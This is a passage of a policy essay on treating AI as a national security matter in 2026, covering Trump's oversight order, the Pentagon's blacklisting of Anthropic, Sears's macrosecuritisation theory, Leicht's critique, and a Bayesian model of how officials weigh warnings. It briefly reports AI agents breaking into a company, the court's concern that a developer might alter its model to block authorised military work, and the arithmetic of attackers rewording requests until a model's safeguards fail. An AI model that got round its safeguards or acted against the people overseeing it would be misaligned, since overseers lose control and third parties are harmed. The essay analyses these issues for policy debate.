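Some of this secrecy is sensible. If testers find that a model can break into the software that runs a water system, publishing the details before the flaw is fixed would help attackers. The order set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can check such flaws and distribute fixes. A university group that found the same flaw would have fewer ways to warn everyone affected without also alerting criminals.

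Security agencies also have staff who can do the work. The NSA employs people who break into computers, and Trump ordered the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. But the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order relies on existing budgets. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give attackers an attractive target.

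The greatest benefit of the national security framing may be attention from politicians and officials. Trump came to office opposed to regulating AI, but his officials later wanted to examine models before release, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls a shift towards federal oversight. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* links the timing to reports about Anthropic's Mythos model, which seem to have made officials more concerned about what such models can do. If so, officials were responding to a new capability, and the framing may have mattered less than the evidence. Senators' attendance at the 2023 forums is weak evidence that the framing attracts attention. Besides the four senators who hosted both forums, five attended at least part of the security forum and two attended the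 risk forum, but their schedules could easily explain the difference.

Officials who treat AI as a security problem may pay attention to only some of its risks. The order's test covers cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to protecting systems from outside attack. Campaigners worried about cyberattacks have gained more from the order than those worried that AI systems will escape human control, though that could change if the same agencies later widen the test.

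### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the government's dealings with the AI industry and the public. Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been intelligence chief since August. The previous White House "AI czar", David Sacks, was a venture capitalist. A month before his appointment to the force, Clayton called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

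The other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of them runs a science agency, and nobody on the list came from the Commerce Department. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

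Still, the force is supposed to listen to more kinds of people than Schumer invited to his security forum. Trump said it would deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies and infrastructure operators. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) also lists these groups among those the force will work with. As an intelligence chief, Clayton can consult people without clearances, and he may do so, but he could then base his recommendations on material they can't see. Their influence will be easier to judge once he reports, especially if he publishes the evidence and the names of the groups he met.

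### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also lose access. Anthropic's case suggests that security arguments give them little protection, because the company had used such arguments more than most of its competitors.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's account starts in March 2025, with a usage policy written for the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said the department insisted in September 2025 on being free to put Claude to "all lawful uses". The company said it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and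 lethal autonomous warfare. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the same two limits.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out these facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Defense Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules but chose a rarely used security law instead. This is close to what securitisation theorists mean by an exceptional measure.

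Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), a court in California suspended one designation on 26 March, and the other went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic in August. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its ‘arrogance’" in criticising the government. She also found that they had no clear basis to think the company would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

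The D.C. Circuit sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains "vital AI technology" during a military conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to block military work the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

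The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

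There is no sign that Anthropic's security arguments protected it, and they may have helped its opponents. If AI is vital to national security, the military has a stronger claim to use it without a company's permission. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made roughly this argument in April when he said the military needed "full access" to any Anthropic models in its sensitive systems, WFMD reported. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to rule for the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

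The two sides disagreed over the terms of a contract, so the warnings did not necessarily cause the dispute. A company that had never mentioned security but insisted on the same two limits might have fared just as badly. Anthropic's security work may also have helped it win military business.

Anthropic's free speech argument did work, at least in California. Lin held that the government had violated the company's First Amendment rights, a ruling she could make because officials had to show her their reasons. Outsiders could also take part, and in April the D.C. Circuit (2026) had briefs from the ACLU, retired senior officers and others. By contrast, a company that disagrees with the NSA's classified verdict on its model has no published way to appeal, and few of its potential allies could see the evidence.

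## The argument that national securitisation makes AI risk worse

Anthropic lost government business when the Pentagon declared it a security risk, and independent scientists lose access to evidence that officials classify. Some critics have a larger worry, that national securitisation makes an AI disaster more likely.

The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed national securitisation for the great powers' failure to deal with earlier threats to humanity. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks people are bringing securitisation about by predicting it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that talk of an AI race and of extinction is eroding existing military safety standards.

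### Ten threats to humanity

Sears wanted to know why the great powers had taken extraordinary action against some dangers to humanity but not others. He answered in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), which he finished not long before he died. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Great powers do enough about a danger to everyone only when they agree that it threatens humanity and that dealing with it comes before their other concerns.
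2. Leaders who see the same danger mainly as a threat to their own state try to get ahead of their rivals, which usually rules out the restraint that would protect everyone.
3. National securitisation of a danger to humanity therefore tends to leave it unsolved, and often makes it worse.

Sears had already suggested in 2020 that a national security approach could aggravate such threats. In the thesis, he used the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases where someone with a good claim to be heard warns of a danger to humanity and offers a way out, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger.

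Sears examined ten cases, three of them in detail. He counted four as at least partial successes: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, protecting the ozone layer, and responding to the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. He classed the other six as failures: international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. He finished the thesis before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, so his assessment of AI doesn't cover the best-known warnings.

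Other scholars might have sorted the cases differently. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his friend, Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggested that Sears had left out a success, the agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles.

### Why nobody gave up the bomb

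The effort to put atomic energy under international control illustrates the argument. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted an international body to control the technology, and some called for a world government. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the years 1944 to 1951 and finds that such radical schemes can win broad support.

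In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy production, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and inspections later.

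Either order left one country exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own bomb programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would give up their only advantage before they could check whether anyone was cheating. Both governments could see that an arms race endangered everyone, but each was more afraid of being the one without the bomb. Talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress by Wu, treats the plan as a serious attempt whose failure led into the arms race.

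Sears saw this as national securitisation defeating an appeal on behalf of humanity. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on his work. Its author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If Stalin never did, even an American government wholly devoted to humanity's survival might have failed to get a deal.

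### Applying Sears to Aschenbrenner

Sears's theory closely fits Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. By one count, the essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before AI began to improve itself very quickly. If Sears is right, a government that adopted Aschenbrenner's view would neglect the danger from the AI itself.

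Aschenbrenner defends his proposed government-led Project by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and be careful. But the Project's backers would first have to convince Congress that winning was a matter of national survival, and then convince the same politicians to stop for six months when their advantage was greatest. The precedents are discouraging. The Manhattan Project carried on after it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

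Aschenbrenner's argument against pausing AI development is also circular. He dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way", which helps him present a national effort as the only option, and then cites the resulting race as a reason nobody can pause. His own forecasts suggest another possibility. If superintelligence will cost trillions that only a frightened government would spend, governments could delay it by not spending the money. This works only if private companies can't raise enough themselves, but investors have so far been very willing to fund them.

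His forecasts also give governments a reason to cooperate. He expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first, so two rivals might both prefer that neither build it. An agreement could be easier to reach than in 1946, because no country would have to give up a weapon it already has.

### Few cases and many possible causes

Sears's ten cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four are about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate, so the ten cover only six subjects. The same few great powers also recur, so one unusual feature of the American–Soviet rivalry could affect several results.

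It is also hard to tell whether the framing caused the failures. The successes on Sears's list mostly required great powers to give up little. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs. Biological weapons added little to the power of a country that already had nuclear ones. Leaders can easily talk about humanity in such cases, but they are likely to talk about national survival when restraint requires a larger sacrifice. The national framing could then be a symptom of the conflict between states rather than its cause. Many leaders see AI as a source of great wealth and military power, so they would have to give up a lot, and changing the language might not help much.

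Scholars have proposed several other causes for the nuclear failures. The 2026 article on lock-in emphasises timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was, and by the time they agreed, governments had built their defences around it. Nuclear deterrence also seems to prevent major wars in most years, while the harm from its eventual failure falls largely on later generations. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of ontological security, the need for a stable sense of who they are. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) say that existing explanations are improvised from case to case. They also say that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has failed, whereas Sears counted two nuclear cases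 as successes.

Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure can hide this problem because it includes an inadequate response by states. Anyone who finds such a failure has therefore found a danger that remains, but has not shown that national securitisation produced it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer the more practical reply that national securitisation can be a step towards protecting humanity, because a government can act against a danger at home before it persuades anyone else. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 for reasons of national security, and countries agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. By this reasoning, one government's fear of AI-designed pathogens may later make a treaty possible. They conclude that the framing of the threat and the measures that follow matter more than whether a government wants to protect its own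 country or humanity. However, Belfield doubted that their example was a success. The American decision made a treaty easier, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

People who prefer macrosecuritisation still have to explain how to achieve it, and how to do so quickly enough if Aschenbrenner's dates are roughly right. They can point out that a moratorium on advanced AI would directly affect far fewer people than deep cuts in fossil fuels. AI companies would also find it harder than oil companies did to deny the danger, because several of their leaders have publicly said that AI could cause human extinction. But the great powers have to agree, and neither Washington nor Beijing promised any limits on development when they began their AI dialogue in 2026. Some safety advocates have concluded that security officials are the only people likely to persuade a Republican government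 to act. Sears's cases give these advocates a reason to worry about what those officials would do, but don't show that a better option is available.

### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

Leicht wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025 in response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does. He counts AI as more securitised whenever decisions about it move from companies and civilian officials to the security services, whether or not anyone has declared a threat to survival. He places the Manhattan Project at the most securitised end of his scale, energy production somewhere in the middle, and the internet near the other end.

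His argument has four parts:

1. In early 2025 nobody had settled whether security institutions would take charge of AI.
2. Influential people who stood to gain from this were describing it as inevitable.
3. Others believed them and shifted their money, research and policy proposals towards security.
4. The predictions were therefore helping to bring about what they predicted.

Leicht thought securitisation would protect the largest AI developers from competitors, since a start-up can undercut a software company more easily than it can undercut an established defence contractor. Firms that sell AI to the military would gain contracts, and he noted that Alexandr Wang's Scale AI had recently won a major one. Safety advocates hoped for Republican support, because a party that dislikes regulating commercial products might agree to make a strategic weapon safer. He suspected that some people predicted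 securitisation simply as a way of saying that AI would be very important.

Leicht also needed to show that the outcome was still open, because a forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive for making it. American defence contracts for AI were small, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was recruiting leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. When Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like car makers than weapons manufacturers.

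Leicht also gave reasons why this might last. Private investors were already paying for the research, and competition kept American companies making progress. The military needed more reliable systems than most businesses did, so it had less use for the current models. Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted less government spending and interference. Governments had left computers and phones mostly to private companies, even though both were strategically important.

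### What happened in 2026

Some of this evidence soon went out of date. Trump had passed up the chance to describe Stargate as a military achievement, but in 2026 he gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence leading roles in AI policy. That year the Pentagon also punished Anthropic over its limits on military use.

Leicht was more accurate about ownership. Private companies still build the models, and the government's tests are voluntary. As he expected, the high cost of a takeover and the government's dislike of interfering with business seem to have prevented nationalisation, but intelligence agencies still take part in testing.

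He had also listed five costs of securitisation. By November 2026 there was some evidence on most of them.

| Cost | Leicht's reason | Events by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker scrutiny | Officials can dismiss outside experts and avoid public debate by citing secrets | CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models |
| Hard to reverse | Companies and agencies want to keep their contracts and budgets | Too early to tell |
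| Conflict and unequal access | Countries without advanced AI may fight before others gain a decisive advantage | Nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue |
| Harm to American AI companies | Less competition and private investment | Anthropic lost military business, but the United States stayed ahead of China |
| New safety risks | Military competition encourages racing and carelessness | Trump rejected "brakes", while several AI executives asked for a slower pace |

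The evidence for weaker scrutiny is good, because the order to CAISI came from security officials. The evidence on access is less clear, since a company may restrict a dangerous model for its own reasons. Leicht called securitisation irreversible, which is too strong, because security institutions sometimes give up control of a technology, though this may take decades. The internet, one of his examples of a technology that avoided securitisation, grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded.

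None of this shows that predictions caused the change. People may instead have predicted securitisation because they correctly foresaw what AI would be able to do. The 2026 measures came after Anthropic built a model that could carry out cyberattacks, which would probably have alarmed officials even if Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks had written nothing. Leicht had allowed for this when he wrote that an external shock could overcome the barriers.

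The predictions might still have influenced what officials did once they were alarmed. Hendrycks wanted ideas to be ready for such a moment, and someone who has read for two years that AI is a matter for the security services may turn to the NSA before the Commerce Department. Testing this would require the drafts of Trump's order and the officials' correspondence. If the officials relied on warnings from their own cyber specialists, the predictions would have had little effect. Leicht's case would be much stronger if the officials copied proposals from people who called securitisation inevitable.

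Advocates who expect securitisation can reasonably reply that they should prepare for it. If they refuse to deal with security officials, the officials may take over anyway and listen only to defence companies. Leicht accepted that preparing a message for a policy change is good political strategy. He objected to people not asking whether the change was a good idea, which advocates can still do while they prepare for it.

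### A threshold for an air-defence gun

Engineers who work on dangerous military systems use "safety" more narrowly than most AI researchers do. They decide how often a particular system may fail in a particular use, and then look for evidence that it fails less often than that. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, fear that race and existential-risk claims are displacing this practice. They argue that:

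1. In a democracy, public institutions decide how much risk people should bear from a technology, and engineers measure whether it stays within that limit.
2. Nobody has set such limits for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have substituted their own definitions of safety, which they justify by the race with China and the danger of extinction.
3. Armed forces that accept these definitions will use systems that the older standards would have rejected.
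4. The attempt to beat China will therefore make American forces and civilians less secure.

Suppose an army has 100 automatic air-defence guns, and a friendly aircraft strays in front of each gun once a year. The gun's software should recognise the aircraft and hold fire. The army will accept one mistaken shot every 50 years. In that time the software will encounter 100 × 50 = 5,000 friendly aircraft, so it can fail in at most one of 5,000 cases, or 0.02% of the time.

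Engineers sort such requirements into safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows a failure rate between 1% and 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The army's limit of 0.02% falls in level 3, which covers 0.01% to 0.1%. An AI model that identified friendly aircraft correctly 98% of the time would have a 2% failure rate and reach only level 1. Without another safeguard, the army would shoot at two of its own aircraft every year.

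Khlaaf and Myers West trace this way of thinking to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people (10⁻⁴ per person), and a design target of one death a year per 100 million people (10⁻⁸ per person). (The passage they quote converts the target to 0.1 deaths per million, which is ten times too high.) Starr thought experts should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse lower standards.

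They call the new definitions "safety revisionism". A safety case used to mean a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a limit already set for a specific use. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes using a safety case to set a target. Companies also test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but those tests are little help to a commander judging whether the model can recognise a friendly aircraft.

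### Did safety advocates weaken the standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say it tested models' general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, before a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent weaknesses and were not recommended for operations.

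They also cite the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models are often inaccurate in Arabic. Another Israeli program estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

These examples are good reasons to worry about how armed forces test AI, but much weaker evidence about who caused the problem. Khlaaf and Myers West claim that AI technologists used the race with China to justify lower standards, and they cite press articles as support, including one by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger from January 2025 and one by Hendrycks and Schmidt from March 2025. Task Force Lima published its summary in December 2024, so neither article could have influenced it. Earlier warnings might have, but Khlaaf and Myers West don't trace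 any of them to the task force's decisions. They also don't show that safety organisations influenced the Israeli military, or name a numerical limit that the Defense Department lowered because of those organisations.

Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon partly contradicts Khlaaf and Myers West's account. The military wanted fewer restrictions, and Anthropic, a company known for warning about extinction, refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that Anthropic had already dropped most of its other restrictions and was still selling the military a general-purpose model. That would support their concern about companies setting the limits, but it doesn't make Anthropic responsible for the Pentagon's demand.

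Safety researchers can also defend their tests. A failure rate works well for accidents, but a criminal who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the question. If a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A failure rate that seems respectable for accidents would therefore give little protection against a patient attacker, so it makes sense to test separately what the attacker could learn. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that such a test can't show that a model is fit to aim a gun, but it was designed for a different danger. An army needs both kinds of test, and it would be a mistake to accept one as a substitute for the other.

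### Whose survival?

People who share Sears's view want governments to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Sears largely supported using the language of security to give such threats more urgency, but he objected to applying it to one state at a time. Khlaaf and Myers West regard claims about extinction as speculative, and think AI companies use them to take decisions away from the public. Governments that followed Sears might sign an emergency moratorium to prevent a disaster that had never happened, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want rules based on measurable failures of particular systems. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits, and accept that this could take years or decades. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 would think that far too slow.

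Leicht agrees with Khlaaf and Myers West that decisions about AI should stay in public view. But he would let companies lead for longer and regulate them through ordinary technology policy, while Khlaaf and Myers West accuse those companies of deciding how many deaths are acceptable. He would also have trouble with a moratorium declared in humanity's name, because the officials who enforced it might need secrecy and special powers too. Sears himself saw some of this difficulty, asking in a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

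Khlaaf and Myers West do not reject national security as a goal. They argue that unreliable AI would put American forces at a disadvantage against China and let adversaries into defence systems. A campaigner could use that argument, without mentioning extinction, to ask the Senate armed services committee to require proof that a model is reliable before the military uses it. Sears's followers would probably support the rule but worry about the argument, because a senator who accepted it might conclude that the United States needed reliable AI weapons before China had them.

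## When officials believe or discount a security warning

Before a senator acts on a warning about AI, she has to decide whether to believe the person giving it. She usually can't test the model herself, and if the evidence is secret, she may never see it. So she has to ask whether this person would give the same warning if there were no danger.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

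Suppose an official reviews 1,000 possible threats, of which 100 were real. A careful adviser warned her about 90 of the real threats and raised 90 false alarms about the other 900. Half of his 180 warnings were true, so his next warning should raise her estimate of the chance that a threat is real from 10% to 50%. An alarmist also warned her about 90 of the real threats, but he raised 540 false alarms. Only 90 of his 630 warnings were true, so his next warning should raise her estimate from 10% to about 14%.

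Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. Let p be the probability that the official gives the threat before anyone warns her. Let h be the chance that the speaker warns her if the threat is real, and f the chance that he warns her if it isn't. Then:

belief after the warning = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table uses a p of 10% and an h of 90% for both advisers, and changes only f, which is 10% for the careful adviser and 60% for the alarmist. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for warnings about AI.

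| Chance of warning without a threat (f) | Belief after the warning | Speaker who might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | Someone who loses money by warning |
| 10% | 50% | A careful expert with nothing to gain |
| 40% | 20% | An expert with several apparent false alarms |
| 60% | 14% | Someone who sells the remedy |
| 90% | 10% | Someone who would give the warning in any case |

A chip maker that tells officials its own chips are helping a hostile army can expect to lose sales, so it has little reason to invent the danger. It also has a reason to keep quiet about real dangers, which lowers h. But if it reported only 30% of them (h = 30%) and almost never raised a false alarm (f = 1%), its warning would still raise the official's belief to 77%. She should take its warnings seriously, but its silence is only weak evidence that there is no danger.

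All three parts of credibility (competence, honesty and having nothing to gain) affect how likely a speaker is to warn of real and imaginary threats. An incompetent speaker can't tell the two apart, so he is about as likely to warn of either. A dishonest speaker, or one who stands to gain, may warn of a threat he knows is imaginary.

The official can't observe the speaker's false-alarm rate, f, directly, so she has to estimate it from his record. Say she starts by assuming a record of one false alarm in ten harmless cases. In the next five cases he warns her every time and nothing happens. That makes six false alarms in 15 harmless cases, or 40%, and his next warning raises her belief that the threat is real to only 20%.

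It may be unfair to discount an advocate because his earlier warnings haven't come true. An AI disaster that hasn't happened yet may still happen, and a danger that people averted because he warned them will look like a false alarm. Officials may also doubt him because of other people's false alarms. A commenter on an online post by Nate Soares, who works on the danger of losing control of AI, wrote that people regularly hear that they should worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and that they learn to ignore such claims without working out the probabilities.

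### "I've heard things"

Officials' reactions to security warnings rarely become public, but a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported an official's reaction to Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "Manhattan Project." Farrow and Marantz discussed the article on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman made the claim repeatedly, and when intelligence officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things."

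Altman wanted government money for OpenAI, so the officials had an obvious reason to think he might make such a claim whether or not it was true, even though OpenAI was then a non-profit. Unlike most people who hear a warning, the officials could also investigate it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme.

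When an official judges a warning, an unsuccessful search for evidence can matter more than the speaker's motive. Suppose Altman's claim had raised an official's belief that a programme existed to 14%, and that American intelligence had an 80% chance of finding the programme if it did exist. If the search found nothing, she should lower her belief to about 3%.

The official who called the claim a sales pitch was judging Altman's motive, but Altman may have believed what he said. Altman may have heard an exaggerated version of China's 2017 plan for AI. The story rests on what people told two reporters years later, and the other outlets repeated it without independently confirming it. It is good evidence that one official discounted one warning, but there is no sign that the episode damaged OpenAI's standing in Washington for long.

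Other executives have mixed warnings with requests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War", Transformer reported. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. An official who applied the same test to Wang as to Altman would discount the advertisement heavily.

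A security warning may work even if officials don't believe it. Samm Sacks, the New America researcher, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is true, an official learns almost nothing about the threat from the word, since everyone uses it. But she may still welcome it because it helps her justify a programme she already wanted. Wang's contracts therefore can't show whether anyone in the Pentagon believed his warnings.

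### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of AI safety rules often say the companies asking for them want to keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller firms can't afford to follow. JD Vance made this argument when he said AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make it harder for new companies to innovate.

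Officials may suspect that a company that expects to profit from a rule will warn of danger whether or not the danger exists. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, and AI executives have given people grounds for it. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace in 2026 might seem to go against his interest, since slowing down could cost Anthropic sales. A sceptic could reply that a company near the front gains if everyone behind it has to slow down too.

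The charge that AI safety rules are a plot by incumbents is weaker against California's SB 1047. The bill covered only the largest models, so its direct costs would have fallen on the richest developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Start-ups worried about an indirect effect, that Meta might stop giving away the models they built on. That would be a real harm, but it would suggest the bill was badly designed rather than intended to protect incumbents.

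In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) says he thinks advocates brought some of this suspicion on themselves. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047 to say much more openly that AI could cause human extinction. In his view, politicians instead saw the bill as an attempt to capture a normal young industry. He describes the bill as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports, although it also required tests. He thinks people notice that this is very little to request if supporters really believed everyone was going to die, and conclude that something is "fishy".

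He argues that officials judge a warning partly by the remedy that comes with it. If an adviser warns of imminent disaster but requests only a trivial measure, officials will doubt his honesty or his judgement. The mismatch can be innocent, though, because people who want a large change often begin with the part they think they can get. Legislators regularly do this themselves and should recognise it.

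A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Soares admitted that the episode couldn't settle the matter, because the veto fit both explanations. He and some of his friends also disagreed about an interview with Vance. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Those friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance had engaged with the problem at all.

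### Saul returns as Paul

In February 2025, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* warned safety advocates against changing only their vocabulary. Leicht imagines Saulus, a head of AI safety whom Congress knows well from his years of calling for limits on open-source models and warning about loss of control. Saulus returns as Paulus, head of AI security, with the same requests. The names refer to the biblical Saul, who became the apostle Paul after a conversion, but Leicht's character has changed only his name and title. Leicht argues that when someone asks how AI security differs from AI safety, Paulus needs a better answer than "security sounds great to Republicans".

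If Paulus would have used the word "security" whether or not there was a security threat, h and f are equal, and hearing the word should not change the official's belief. It could also damage his credibility, because she may wonder what else he says only because she wants to hear it.

Leicht thinks reframing proposals for different audiences worked better in 2023. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts, who could explain the technology and add a warning. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly and later founded the AI Safety Institute. An advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big technology companies. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. A Republican who recognised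 a proposal as one Democrats had made the year before would probably reject it, however cleverly it was reframed.

Leicht advised advocates to change their agenda before its name. They had already added secure data centres and export controls to their requests, but he thought this had done little for their reputation because they had given nothing up. He asked which of their 2023 proposals they would drop, and wondered whether people who still worried about securitisation and arms races could honestly call their programme a security programme. He suggested that they might even distance themselves from state AI bills that others associated with them, in order to win trust.

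This fits the model, because an advocate who only wants a more attractive label has little reason to give up a policy for it. An official who sees an advocate make that concession can therefore be more confident that the advocate's views have changed. However, advocates who give up the policies they think most important may gain credibility but no longer have a policy worth using it to promote.

Leicht's claim that officials would see through a new label is his judgement of how politics works. He offers no interviews with them or tests of their reactions. The American and British safety institutes changed their names in 2025 and kept much of their work, but this is poor evidence about how Congress would treat a campaigner. Governments chose those names themselves, so no official had reason to feel tricked.

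Some advocates also have a better answer than Paulus. A researcher who has always worked on AI and biological weapons can call it a security problem without changing the work. A new title is also less suspicious when it follows new evidence, and by the summer of 2026 an advocate who was asked what had changed could point to AI agents that had broken into a real company.

### When experts contradict each other

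A commenter on Leicht's essay compared the decline of the neutral expert with the American debate over a nuclear test ban, quoting the abstract of a history article. According to the abstract, scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise to make the case, and scientists with equal credentials then disputed it. This weakened the ban as an arms control measure and damaged the public's image of scientists as objective experts.

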